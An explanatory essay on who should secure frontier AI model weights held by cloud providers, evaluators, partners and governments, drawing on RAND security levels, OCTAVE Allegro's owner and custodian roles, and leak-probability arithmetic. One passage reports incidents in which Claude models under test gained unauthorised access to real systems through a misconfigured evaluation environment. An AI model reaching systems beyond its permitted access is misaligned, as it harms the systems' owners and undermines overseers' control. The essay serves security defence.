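# Who is responsible for securing frontier AI model weights held by third parties

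## What it means for someone else to hold a model's weights

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a fixed design, called its architecture, and a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little to improve the model's outputs, and the final weights encode what the model can do. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture and suitable computers can run the model without its maker.

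The developer, the organisation that trained the model, often keeps the weights in data centres rented from cloud companies rather than on its own machines. It may also send copies to outside testers, government sites or business partners. Long before AI, people working in computer security had to decide who should protect information that one party claims and another holds. Security frameworks usually assign an owner to set the requirements and a custodian to carry them out, and define containers as the places and people that hold the information. How well this arrangement suits AI depends first on what kind of thing the weights are.

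Most of the current vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND. The report concerns frontier models, those that match or exceed the most capable models existing when their developers built them. It focused on the weights because everything expensive about developing such a model goes into producing them. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs. They need only the architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

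### Size, and why theft is permanent

A model with a trillion parameters fits in a file of about one terabyte at one byte per parameter, or about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

That is large enough to slow a thief on a network. Moving a terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, and more than nine days at ten megabits per second. Defenders therefore try to limit outgoing bandwidth. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, lists such a limit as one of ten weight-protection controls in its latest risk report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is. But a terabyte also fits on a portable drive, and a bandwidth limit doesn't stop someone with physical access to the machine from copying the weights, so security depends as much on who controls the building as on who configures the network.

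Once a copy of the weights gets out, the developer cannot recall it. A company can change a leaked password or revoke a leaked encryption key, but stolen weights keep working, and the thief can copy them without limit. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that a thief can remove the safety training a developer added before release, and that the developer no longer has any say in who uses the model or for what. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

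Some developers publish their weights. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, said in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that people who run such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards. RAND excluded published models, since guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing. The question of who must secure the weights arises only while the developer is trying to keep them closed.

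### Stored, transported, processed

Weights can be in three states, and a holder's power over them differs in each.

Stored weights, including backups and the intermediate versions that developers save during training, are files on a disk. Encryption protects them well because a holder that has the disk but not the key has only scrambled data. RAND recommends keeping weights on servers and off personal devices, with the keys in a separate management system. But Thiergart said in 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to move them back into data centres.

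Weights in transport are moving between sites, for instance from the cluster that trained them to the data centres that serve users, or from a developer to a partner. They travel over an encrypted connection or on a physical drive. Encryption protects them in transit, but the recipient must receive both the file and the decryption key, and from then on the sender depends on the recipient to keep the weights secure.

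Weights are hardest to protect while they are being processed. To answer a request, specialised chips called accelerators multiply the weights by numbers that represent the user's text, and they ordinarily need the unencrypted values to do it. The server therefore normally decrypts the weights as it loads them into accelerator memory, where they stay for as long as the model is in service. During that time, someone with deep enough control of the machine can in principle read them, however well they were encrypted on disk. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by using hardware designed to keep data hidden even from the machine's operator. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked it fourth in importance among everything the field should work on.

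Third parties can hold a model's weights to different degrees. A storage company that keeps an encrypted backup without the key has very little access to them, while a company that runs the model for paying users potentially has full access.

### Who the holders are

A holder is any party on whose machines, premises or media a copy sits, whatever duties it has accepted. The main kinds are these:

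- A cloud provider runs the data centres in which the developer trains the model or serves it to users.
- A contractor does a job for the developer, such as keeping backups, that puts a copy on the contractor's systems.
- An outside evaluator tests the model for dangerous abilities, and may need the weights themselves if the tests involve altering the model or examining its internals.
- A government site runs a copy on its own network, sometimes one that the developer's staff cannot enter.
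- A commercial partner offers the model, or products built on it, from infrastructure that the partner controls.
- A customer runs the model on its own premises, often because its data may not leave them.

Many contractors, evaluators and customers never hold a model's weights. They send requests through an interface called an API to a model that runs elsewhere, and receive only its answers. In April 2026, according to ai.rud.is's account of Anthropic's risk report, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's API. They had access to several models, including the powerful Mythos Preview, for roughly two weeks. Anthropic closed the hole the day it learned of it, which ended the contractors' access because they had never held the weights. If a vendor had held a copy, cancelling the key would not have stopped it from running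 the model.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

A party can be responsible for a copy of a model's weights in four senses. It can have the task of securing the copy, which includes turning on encryption, installing updates and checking badges at the door. It can be answerable for the outcome, so that others may demand an explanation from it and blame it for a failure even if someone else did the work. It can be legally liable, so that a court or regulator can make it pay or punish it. Or it can have the power to act, meaning that it can in practice prevent or stop harm, whether or not it has a duty to do so.

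In a small company, the same person or team tends to hold all four kinds of responsibility. When a third party holds the weights, each kind can fall to a different organization or person. Suppose a developer licenses a model to a software company, which runs it on rented cloud machines and hires a contractor to manage access. The contractor leaves a storage folder open, and an intruder starts copying the weights. The contractor had the task of controlling access. The developer is answerable because it assured the public that its weights were safe, and the public will expect it to explain what happened. The software company is liable because its licence obliges it to pay for the loss of any copy in its care. Only the cloud provider can see the traffic leaving and cut the connection in time, but its contract may not require it to watch.

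Responsibility in real incidents is split in a similar way, though less neatly than in this invented example. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual cyber safeguards for testing, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because of a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment. The incidents concerned the models' behaviour, not the theft of weights, but Anthropic publicly explained a fault that lay in the third party's environment.

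A contract that makes the customer "responsible for access control" usually assigns the task but may barely address the other three meanings of "responsible", and disputes after a breach tend to start over those meanings.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security practitioners divide security into confidentiality (only authorised parties can read or copy the information), integrity (nobody has altered it without permission) and availability (authorised parties can use it when they need it). Theft of a model's weights is a failure of confidentiality. An intruder who plants a hidden behaviour in the model breaks its integrity, and one who wipes the only copy breaks its availability.

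RAND considered only theft, copying and mimicry, leaving integrity and availability out of scope although it acknowledged that they were important. That omission looks more serious now than it did in 2024. Thiergart argued that sabotage becomes more tempting as developers hand more of their research to AI models, because a rival who quietly degrades a model then might gain a lead that the victim never closes. A holder can fail its developer badly by letting someone tamper with a copy of the weights, even if it keeps every copy secret.

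Extra copies improve availability and integrity but weaken confidentiality. A second data centre keeps the service running when the first fails, and a clean reference copy lets the developer detect tampering by comparison. But each copy is also another one that could be stolen. RAND noted that an otherwise comprehensive defence fails if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. If a developer with excellent security sends its weights to a poorly defended evaluator, a thief can steal them from the evaluator instead.

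### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five levels of security against theft, SL1 to SL5, based on the kind of attacker each should stop. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. They then estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one.

| Level | Attack the system should stop | Who might carry it out |
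|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and more experienced hackers attacking at random |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups pursuing a low priority |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups, in operations that the top states can mount over 100 times a year |
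| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attacker, but SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system can do so. RAND also lists measures for each level, which it calls informational benchmarks, not a standard or compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely on the two highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

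RAND wrote its measures for AI organisations to apply to their own security, and it named the roles of different actors as a subject for further work. Its scale therefore rates how well a copy of the weights is protected without specifying who must protect it. The measures still involve third parties. At SL1, RAND's entry for the physical security of weights is the data centres of cloud providers. At SL3, the supply chain must be about as secure as the developer itself. At SL4, the developer can no longer trust software assurances at critical points and must build protections into hardware. RAND said this may change how data centres are set up, and a developer that rents its data centres cannot make those changes alone.

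Weights are also harder to secure in some countries than in others. RAND mostly assumed that a foreign state would steal weights in secret, but it warned that organisations will find it significantly harder to protect them in countries whose intelligence services have a history of running operations against targets on their own soil. The warning presumably applies equally to a copy that a developer places in such a country.

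### What has changed since 2024

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scale. It renamed the original levels "weight security levels" (WSL1 to WSL5) and added five "insight security levels" (ISL1 to ISL5) for the techniques and know-how behind a model. A developer might reasonably aim for WSL4 and ISL2 at once. But the two kinds of security are not fully separate, because a holder that can read the weights may learn some of the methods that produced them.

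Others have worked on Security Level 5, the top of the scale, which RAND in 2024 considered not yet achievable. The Security Level 5 Task Force has more than 50 participants. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists data centre operators, chip providers and people from the AI developers among them. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first version of a standard written specifically for AI data centres. Sella Nevo, who led the original RAND report, has called for a national effort to reach this level in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

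Public estimates of developers' security levels are informal. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. A more recent estimate from the Financial Times is no higher. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. That report relies on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the companies' practices, as saying on the record that the two are "not even fully" at SL3.

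Anthropic's protections are designed to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to ai.rud.is's summary of the company's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic treats sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state attackers as out of scope, and says no frontier developer is yet secure against them. It also expects security to get harder, partly because it keeps adding computing capacity from different providers, some with less mature security than others.

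## Assets, containers, owners and custodians

OCTAVE Allegro is a method that organisations use to assess risks to their information. The Software Engineering Institute, a US government-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, released it in 2007 as a newer version of its Operationally Critical Threat, Asset, and Vulnerability Evaluation (OCTAVE). *Introducing OCTAVE Allegro* (Caralli, Stevens and colleagues, 2007) illustrates the method with a hospital's billing database and predates the first large language models by about a decade. Its vocabulary still suits model weights fairly well, because it separates the information from the places that hold it.

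Earlier versions of the method treated people, software, hardware and information all as assets. Users found this confusing, and some defined their assets too broadly or too narrowly to assess. Allegro starts from information alone. Servers, buildings and staff enter the assessment only because they hold information. In this approach, a data centre matters as one of the places that hold the weights.

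### The eight steps in brief

1. Define what counts as a low, medium or high impact on the organisation in areas such as money, reputation and safety, and rank the areas by importance.
2. Choose a critical information asset and write its profile, which names its owner and its security requirements.
3. Map every container that holds the asset.
4. Brainstorm "areas of concern", meaning real situations that could threaten the asset in those containers.
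5. Turn each concern into a threat scenario with an actor, a means, a motive and an outcome, and use questionnaires to find scenarios that the brainstorm missed.
6. Write down what each scenario would do to the organisation.
7. Score each risk by multiplying the rank of each impact area by the size of the impact (from 1 to 3) and adding up the results.
8. Decide whether to accept, defer, mitigate or transfer each risk, and choose controls for the containers concerned.

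A first assessment of one asset can take several days. Most of the method's guidance on responsibility is in Steps 2 and 3.

### Step 2: the profile and the owner

The profile fits on one worksheet. The assessors name the asset, explain why it is critical, describe it in terms that everyone in the organisation accepts, and then record its owner. Caralli and colleagues define owners as the individuals with primary responsibility for an asset's "viability, survivability, and resiliency". Owners set the security requirements and make sure the organisation's protections meet them. The assessors should record the owner's position as well as the name, because staff may leave.

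The worksheet guidance gives several questions for finding the owner: who has primary responsibility for the information, whose business processes depend on it most, who would set its value, and who would suffer most from a compromise. In the hospital example, the owner is the director of patient billing and collection. At an AI developer, the questions could have different answers. The head of research made the model, the product division depends on it for revenue, and the people who would suffer most from its theft may have no connection with the company. The method allows an asset to have several owners within an organisation.

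Caralli and colleagues warn that some owners don't know they are owners. Often the true owners are business experts who "abdicate their responsibilities" to the IT department and leave every security decision to it. The organisation then mistakes the IT department for the owner. A developer could make the same mistake with its infrastructure team or cloud provider if the people who decide what the model is for never specify how much protection it needs.

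The rest of the profile covers confidentiality, integrity, availability and legal requirements, and the assessors mark one requirement as the most important. For a closed frontier model, the profile might allow only the serving software and a named list of engineers to read the weights, and only the training team to replace them, with a second person's approval. It might also require the weights to be available to the public service at all hours. The assessors might mark confidentiality as the most important requirement.

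These requirements apply to the information, not to the machine that stores it. Caralli and colleagues say they stay with an asset for its whole useful life, wherever it is and whoever has custody of it, inside or outside the organisation. The method therefore gives a developer that requires two-person approval in its own offices no basis for waiving it when a partner receives a copy.

The method measures impact by the effect on the organisation's own mission and objectives, and its standard safety worksheet covers the lives and health of customers and staff. This weakness matters more for weights than for billing records, because someone who steals a dangerous model may use it against people who are neither customers nor staff. A developer that filled in the standard worksheets in good faith could arrive at requirements that match its own expected losses but fall well short of the public's.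 It could add harm to the public in the worksheets' blank rows, but nothing requires it to.

### Step 3: containers and custodians

A container is any place that stores, transports or processes an information asset. Assessors fill in three maps, one for technical containers such as servers, applications and networks, one for physical containers such as paper files and backup tapes, and one for people who know the information. Each map has an internal and an external half.

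The assessors also try to record who owns each container, since its owner may not own the asset inside. A cloud company, for example, can own servers without owning the weights on them. According to Caralli and colleagues, the container's owner often becomes the custodian of the information inside it. Unlike someone who merely has a copy, custodians "accept responsibility" for the assets in the containers they manage, and they protect them according to the asset owner's requirements.

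Caralli and colleagues then give three rules that connect containers to security.

An organisation protects an asset by placing controls on its container. For a customer database, it restricts who can enter the server room and who can reach the database over the network. An encrypted file stays protected wherever someone sends it, but the key needs a safe container of its own. Once a machine has decrypted the weights to run the model, their protection depends on that machine's controls.

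An asset is secure to the extent that the controls protecting it meet its security requirements. For example, a data centre provider may have excellent defences against outsiders but few against its own administrators. Those defences would satisfy an owner who requires only that outsiders stay out, but not one who requires that no provider employee can read the weights.

Any weakness in a container also makes the asset inside it less secure. For example, a flaw in a server's remote management software makes the weights stored on that server less secure, even though the weight file itself has not changed.

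Containers often hold several assets whose owners have different security requirements. The controls must then meet the strictest owner's requirements, so some assets get more protection than they need. More often, Caralli and colleagues say, the controls fail to meet the needs of all the assets, sometimes because the organisation applied the same default controls to every similar machine. They suggest that the owner of a demanding asset move it elsewhere. A developer can do this by asking for dedicated machines or changing provider. However, moving a file means copying it and deleting the original, and a developer that leaves a provider may have to rely on the provider's assurance that it deleted the file.

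### Outside providers, and whether an outsider can be a custodian

Organisations were already outsourcing their computing in 2007, when Caralli and colleagues described the risks. A service provider that doesn't know an asset's security requirements may apply controls that are too weak. The problem gets worse if the provider hires other companies, for instance to store data, without the asset owner's knowledge. Caralli and colleagues say the organisation must therefore identify every location of its information, including those it doesn't control.

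This is hard to do in practice because the owner has to list companies it may not know about, and only the provider can identify them. The method cannot make the provider name them, so disclosure depends on contracts.

The text is also inconsistent about what to call these companies. Its formal definition describes custodians as "individuals in the organization", which, read strictly, excludes every cloud provider, evaluator and partner. Elsewhere, though, Caralli and colleagues write of custodians inside or outside the organisation, and of containers under the "custodial control" of suppliers. Their hospital example doesn't resolve the inconsistency. In it, a storage company transports and keeps the hospital's backup tapes, and the hospital's IT department manages the relationship. The custodian could be either the storage company or whoever in the IT department deals with it.

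Whether custodians must be insiders affects who is responsible after a breach. If they must be, the employee who managed the supplier is responsible for the failure, and the supplier only owns the container that was breached. This view has some merit, because the asset's owner can give orders to a colleague but not to another company. But that colleague can't control who enters the supplier's facility, so the people who can carry out the owner's requirements are outside the company.

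Later guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes the broader view. Its *Cyber Resilience Review (CRR) Question Set with Guidance* (2020) is a questionnaire for organisations, based on methods from the same Carnegie Mellon institute. It defines both owners and custodians as people or organisational entities "internal or external to the organization", and its examples of custodians include a cloud service provider. Under the guidance, the owner reviews every request for access and, if someone else is the custodian, communicates the approval in writing. Under that rule, an evaluator holding a developer's weights could not give a researcher access to them without the developer's approval.

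A harder problem arises when an outsider becomes an owner. In the hospital example, bills go to insurance companies over the internet, and the method treats the insurer as the owner of the information once a bill arrives. This is hard to reconcile with the principle that requirements stay with an asset for life, since a new owner can presumably set new ones. Stevens, Caralli and Willke (2005), in *Information Asset Profiling*, had already observed that the distinction between ownership and custodianship becomes less clear as information passes to partners, customers and suppliers.

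One way to reconcile the two is to look at what the recipient does with the information. The insurer uses the bill for its own business, while the storage company keeps the tapes for the hospital. A company that stores a developer's backups resembles the storage company. A commercial partner that runs the model for its own customers is more like the insurer. A developer that wants such a partner to remain a custodian should say so in the agreement, because the partner will have reasons to think it is not one.

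### One model's weights on the map

The following example is invented. A developer trains a model on machines rented from cloud provider A and serves it to the public from provider B. It keeps versions from late in training on its own file server and a spare copy in an office safe. An outside evaluator has a copy for testing, and a government agency runs another on its own network. Provider A has hired a storage company to keep backup drives. The developer has named its vice-president for models as the asset's owner.

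| Container | Its owner | Custodian | Who sets the requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical, internal:** research file server | Developer's infrastructure department | Head of storage | Vice-president |
| **Technical, external:** rented training cluster | Provider A | Provider A for buildings and hardware, the developer's infrastructure team for accounts | Vice-president, through the contract with A |
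| **Technical, external:** servers for the public service | Provider B | Provider B and the developer's infrastructure team, divided in the same way | Vice-president, through the contract with B |
| **Technical, external:** evaluator's test server | Evaluator | Evaluator's head of security | Vice-president, through the testing agreement |
| **Physical, internal:** encrypted drive in an office safe | Developer's facilities department | Developer's security manager | Vice-president |
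| **Physical, external:** backup drives in a vault | Storage company | None, because the company doesn't know what it holds | Vice-president in principle, but nobody has told the company |
| **Physical, external:** drive in a secure room at the agency | Government agency | Agency's security officer | Vice-president and the agency, whose own rules also apply |
| **People, internal:** engineers who know the architecture and can export the weights | Not applicable (research department) | The engineers, under their manager | Vice-president |
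| **People, external:** evaluator's researchers who know the architecture | Not applicable (evaluator) | The researchers, under their employer | Vice-president, through the testing agreement |

The last column barely changes from row to row, as expected if requirements belong to the asset, but the vice-president's ability to enforce those requirements varies. The developer's own storage team will follow an instruction, while providers A and B will do what their contracts require. The agency may consider the vice-president's request and still follow its own rules.

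The entry for the vault is the most useful one on the map. It reveals the unknown subcontractor that Caralli and colleagues worried about, and its missing custodian shows the assessors where to act. They could get the company to agree to the requirements, have provider A bring the drives back, or check that the drives are encrypted with a key the company can't obtain. In practice, the developer would probably never have learned of the vault, so the map would have omitted it.

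The people rows fit model weights less well. A person can be a container for information that they can remember. Caralli and colleagues give the example of an employee who alone knows the paint formulas for a new line of cars. Nobody can remember a trillion numbers, but engineers do remember the architecture, the passwords and the training methods, which are separate assets. For the weights, staff matter mainly because they could take a copy or let someone else take one, and Step 5 of the method covers this by treating them as actors in threat scenarios. The people map is still worth filling in, because a thief who has the weights also needs the architecture. Its worksheet records each person's department or organisation instead of an owner.

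The map omits decryption keys because they contain no weights. Keys need their own profile and map, and it helps to compare the two maps. If provider A's systems hold both the encrypted file and its key, encryption does little to keep provider A out.

A public service may run on thousands of machines, with software starting and stopping copies of the model all day. Caralli and colleagues call an assessment a snapshot and recommend repeating it after any significant change, but a map of individual servers would be out of date within hours. It is probably more sensible to map clusters, each under one operator and one set of controls, although a single badly configured machine could then go unnoticed.

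### Why the number of copies matters

Suppose five containers each hold a full copy of the weights, and their chances of leaking it in a given year are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured such rates for real holders. If the containers fail independently of one another, the chance that none of them leaks is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.885,

so the chance of at least one leak is about 11.5 per cent. That is more than twice the chance at the worst container alone. Since nobody can recall leaked weights, the risk also accumulates with time: if the yearly figure stays the same, the chance of a leak within three years is about 31 per cent.

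Improving the best containers achieves little. Making both 1 per cent containers perfect would lower the yearly chance only to 9.7 per cent, whereas withdrawing the copy from the 5 per cent container would lower it to 6.8 per cent. A developer with limited money should therefore consider carefully whether its weakest holder needs a copy.

Real failures are often correlated, since several holders may run the same software or one administrator may have access to several sites. If the five individual chances stay fixed, this clustering lowers the chance of at least one leak in a year. That chance is 12 per cent if no two containers ever leak in the same year, and 5 per cent if leaks coincide as often as possible, so that the other containers leak only in years when the weakest one does.

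This offers limited reassurance, because the individual chances rarely stay fixed. An assessor who judges each container separately can easily overlook a weakness that they share. Suppose all five rely on the same remote administration tool, and the original figures omit a 2 per cent yearly chance that an intruder takes over the tool and reaches every copy. The chance of at least one leak then rises to about 13.3 per cent. The same intruder could also wipe or alter all five copies. If the containers failed independently, the chance of all five failing in one year would be about three in a billion. With the shared tool it is at least one in fifty, which matters a great deal to a developer relying on spare copies for availability.

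This arithmetic does not come from OCTAVE Allegro, which grades the probability of security events as high, medium or low, and makes even that optional, because Caralli and colleagues consider it hard to quantify accurately. Their caution is reasonable, since an assessor who writes "3 per cent" next to an evaluator's name is mostly guessing. But even if the figures are wrong, extra copies add risk, and the weakest holder contributes more of it than any other single holder.

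The coarse grades can hide both. Suppose a developer ranks safety at 5, reputation at 4, finance at 3, fines at 2 and productivity at 1, and judges that theft of the weights would have a high impact on the first three areas, a medium one on fines and a low one on productivity. The risk score is (5 × 3) + (4 × 3) + (3 × 3) + (2 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 41, out of a possible 45. The score is the same for every container because the loss is the same. Only the probability grade can differ between containers, and most assessors would mark all five containers above as "low".

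In Caralli and colleagues' sample matrix, a risk with a high score and a low probability falls into a group whose suggested treatment is to defer or accept. They caution against relying on the matrix alone and against accepting any risk with serious consequences. Assessors can also group the risk worksheets and look for patterns. But the method has no step for combining probabilities across containers, so a team could defer five low-probability risks without noticing that their combined probability is more than one in ten.

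### Where one asset ends and another begins

A developer usually has more than one file of weights, including versions saved during training, compressed versions, versions adapted for particular customers and smaller models trained to imitate the large one. If these count as one asset, they share an owner and a set of requirements, but if they count as separate assets, each needs its own profile, and weaker protection could be enough for some.

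Existing guidance leaves room for judgement about what counts as one asset. Caralli and colleagues want each asset's description to have clear boundaries, and their examples range from a single vendor database to all of a practice's paper medical records. Archives New Zealand warns that a grouping can be too broad to give enough detail for managing it, or so fine that there are too many assets to manage, and advises grouping information by business need rather than technology. Similarly, a reasonable test for weights is whether the owner would set the same requirements for two files. A large difference in what a thief could gain from them is then a good reason to treat them as separate assets, but a difference in file format is not.

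**Checkpoints** are copies of the weights that a developer saves during training so that it can resume after a fault. The last few are nearly as good as the finished model and belong to the same asset. An early one may be almost useless to run, but a thief could continue training from it and avoid paying for the training already done. A developer might put early checkpoints in a second asset with lighter requirements, but deleting them is simpler and removes containers from the map.

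**Quantised** versions store each number with fewer bits, which makes the model smaller and cheaper to run. They often perform almost as well as the original. Going from 16 bits per parameter to four cuts the file to a quarter of its size, which also makes it quicker to steal. By the test above, a quantised version is the same asset as the original, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a lesser by-product and keep it on a less secure test server.

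**Fine-tuned** versions have had further training for a particular purpose, sometimes on a customer's private data. They keep most of the original model's abilities, so the developer's requirements still apply, but the customer may have its own requirements for what its data added. Some fine-tuning methods store the changes in a small separate file, called an adapter, which does nothing without the original weights. The adapter and the original weights are then two assets, and the customer can own the adapter. Once someone merges them into one set of weights, they are no longer separate assets. Archives New Zealand suggests that where a piece of information could belong to two assets, an organisation should choose one to avoid conflicts of ownership and control. That works inside an archive, but a developer and its customer may well choose differently.

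A **distilled** model is a new, usually smaller model trained on the outputs of a larger one. It contains none of the original's weights and is normally a separate asset, with requirements that depend on its own capabilities. An outsider can try to distil a model by sending it large numbers of questions through an API and training on the answers. This method can reproduce some of the model's abilities without copying the weights out of a container, so the container map does not cover it and controls designed to stop the file from leaving won't prevent it.

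Weights in use raise the opposite difficulty, because one asset may be in many places at once. A large model doesn't fit in one accelerator's memory, so the software divides it among several accelerators, each holding and processing a part. Every accelerator is a container under the definition. But when one operator runs them all under the same controls, the cluster is the more useful unit, because anyone who can read one accelerator's memory can probably read the rest.

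Dividing the weights between separate organisations would make theft less likely but loss more likely. Suppose two holders each have half of the weights, with independent yearly chances of a leak of 3 and 5 per cent. A thief who needs both halves succeeds in about 0.15 per cent of years. That figure is somewhat optimistic, since half of a model's weights may save a capable thief some of the work of rebuilding the other half. If 3 and 5 per cent were instead the yearly chances that each holder loses its half, and there were no spare copy, the model would become unusable in about 7.9 per cent of years. Keeping two full copies would have the opposite effect, making leaks more likely and losses less likely.

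### A holder that never accepted the owner's requirements

The storage company in the worked map has a copy of the weights but has not agreed to anything about them. It is a custodian under some definitions but not others.

Caralli and colleagues define custodians by their acceptance of responsibility, whereas some American states define them by possession. The California Department of Technology's *Who is an Information Asset Custodian?* defines custodians as "individuals in physical or logical possession of information", though it also describes them as responsible for the information's care. *Data Custodian*, from Virginia's state IT agency (VITA), similarly describes an individual or organisation in possession of data, but specifies that the custodian holds the data for its owners and has a duty to protect it from unauthorised access, alteration, destruction or use.

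California's phrase about possession, read alone, would make someone who stole a model's weights a custodian, because the thief possesses them. Virginia's addition is useful because it excludes the thief, who isn't keeping anything on the owner's behalf. It probably includes the storage company, which holds the drives for provider A, which holds them for the developer.

For a developer trying to prevent a theft, the acceptance test is better than the possession test because it makes a missing custodian visible. The custodian column stays empty until somebody has agreed to do the work. Under the possession test, the storage company could bear the duty without knowing it exists, and would go on treating the drives like any other customer's, with controls meant for ordinary records such as payroll. The possession test does prevent a holder from escaping the role by declining to sign, and it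 extends the duty to subcontractors that the developer has never met. It may seem fairer after a theft, when people are looking for someone to blame.

While the column is empty, the asset's owner is responsible for the gap. The UK government is firmer about this than Caralli and colleagues are. Its departments have had to appoint information asset owners since a 2008 review of data handling, and its *Guidance on the information asset owner role*, updated in October 2025, sets out their duties. The owner should be a senior individual with the authority to decide on access to the information and on its use, retention and disposal. Owners may delegate operational responsibilities "but not accountability", so an owner who hands over the task of securing a copy remains answerable for the result.

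The British scheme's nearest equivalent to a custodian is the information asset manager, who looks after information in a particular business area. Unlike an OCTAVE custodian, who has accepted a duty of their own, the manager acts under delegation from the owner. When information goes elsewhere, the owner must make sure that data sharing agreements or memorandums of understanding are in place.

If a developer adopted this rule, its vice-president could not deflect questions about a leak to the cloud provider. Some may object that it is unfair to hold someone accountable for storage they can't access. The usual reply is that the owner could have refused to let the copy leave. This is persuasive for copies held by an evaluator or a backup company, provided that the owner knew about the copy and could still demand its deletion. It is weaker for the copy held by the government agency, which may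 not give the drive back.

The agency's copy might also gain a second owner. The UK guidance applies to government bodies, not AI companies, but a British department that held a developer's weights could list them in its own register of information assets and name one of its senior officials as their owner. The developer's vice-president and the department's official would then both be accountable for the same file, and the guidance has no rule for who decides when to delete it.

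## How responsibility is split between developers and cloud providers

In the worked map, Provider A and the developer's infrastructure team shared the custodian's job for the rented training cluster. Provider A looked after the buildings and hardware, and the infrastructure team managed the accounts. Cloud companies call this "shared responsibility", a written division of security controls between a provider and its customer.

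*Data protection*, documentation from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes the usual split. AWS protects the infrastructure that runs its cloud, while customers keep control of the content they put there and configure the services they use. This works well for a bank that stores its records with AWS, but only sometimes for an AI developer, because a developer can be AWS's customer, its supplier, or both.

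### How the line moves

How much the provider does depends on what the customer buys. With rented machines, the provider supplies the building, the hardware and usually a hypervisor, which is software that divides one physical machine among several customers. The customer installs an operating system and everything that runs on it. With a managed platform, the provider also runs the operating system and much of the software that serves the model, and the customer supplies the model file and the settings. With a finished service, the provider runs everything and the customer just sends requests. A typical division looks like this:

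| Task | Rented machines | Managed platform | Finished service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding the building | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Updating the hypervisor | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Updating the operating system | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Configuring the software that runs the model | Customer | Both | Provider |
| Deciding which of the customer's staff get access | Customer | Customer | Customer |

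The more tasks the provider takes on, the more access it has to the weights. A developer that rents machines decides where the weight file is stored, who can open it and when to decrypt it. On a managed platform, the provider's software usually loads the file, so that software must be able to decrypt it. The customer of a finished service never has the weights, which belong to the provider or to a developer not shown in the table.

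A developer that rents machines from a cloud provider depends on the security of the layers beneath its own. Whoever controls a hypervisor can usually read the memory of the systems running on it, unless special hardware prevents this. A developer can therefore do all of the customer's security tasks perfectly and still have its weights stolen through a flaw in the provider's layers.

### Where the parties write it down

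ISO/IEC 27017, an international code of practice for cloud security, builds on ISO/IEC 27002, a general catalogue of security controls. For many of those controls, the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 27017 gives separate advice to customers and providers. It also adds a control under which the two parties agree on their security roles and document them. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) publishes the same text as its own standard. *Cloud computing*, a collection of ITU standards, includes advice relevant to weights: customers that manage their own encryption keys, or use a separate service to manage them, should not let the cloud provider store and manage those keys. But this is advice, and the parties still have to work out the split themselves.

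FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services for its agencies, requires more detail. In its established process, a provider states whether it, the customer or both will carry out each control in NIST Special Publication 800-53, a federal catalogue. A provider can also inherit a control from another approved service. For example, a software company that runs on AWS can rely on AWS's security guards. The customer responsibility matrix lists what the agency must do.

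Each matrix describes a single service, so it is much more exact than a general diagram. However, the customer in each matrix is a federal agency protecting federal information. If the service sells access to an AI model, the weights are part of the provider's system, and an outside developer that made them is neither the provider nor the customer.

The AI Controls Matrix, from an industry body called the Cloud Security Alliance, covers more parties. Its guidance addresses five roles: model providers, application providers, orchestrated service providers (which connect models to other software), AI customers and cloud service providers. The matrix has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, and a column records who owns each one (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). One domain, Model Security, has 13 controls and includes the protection of weights.

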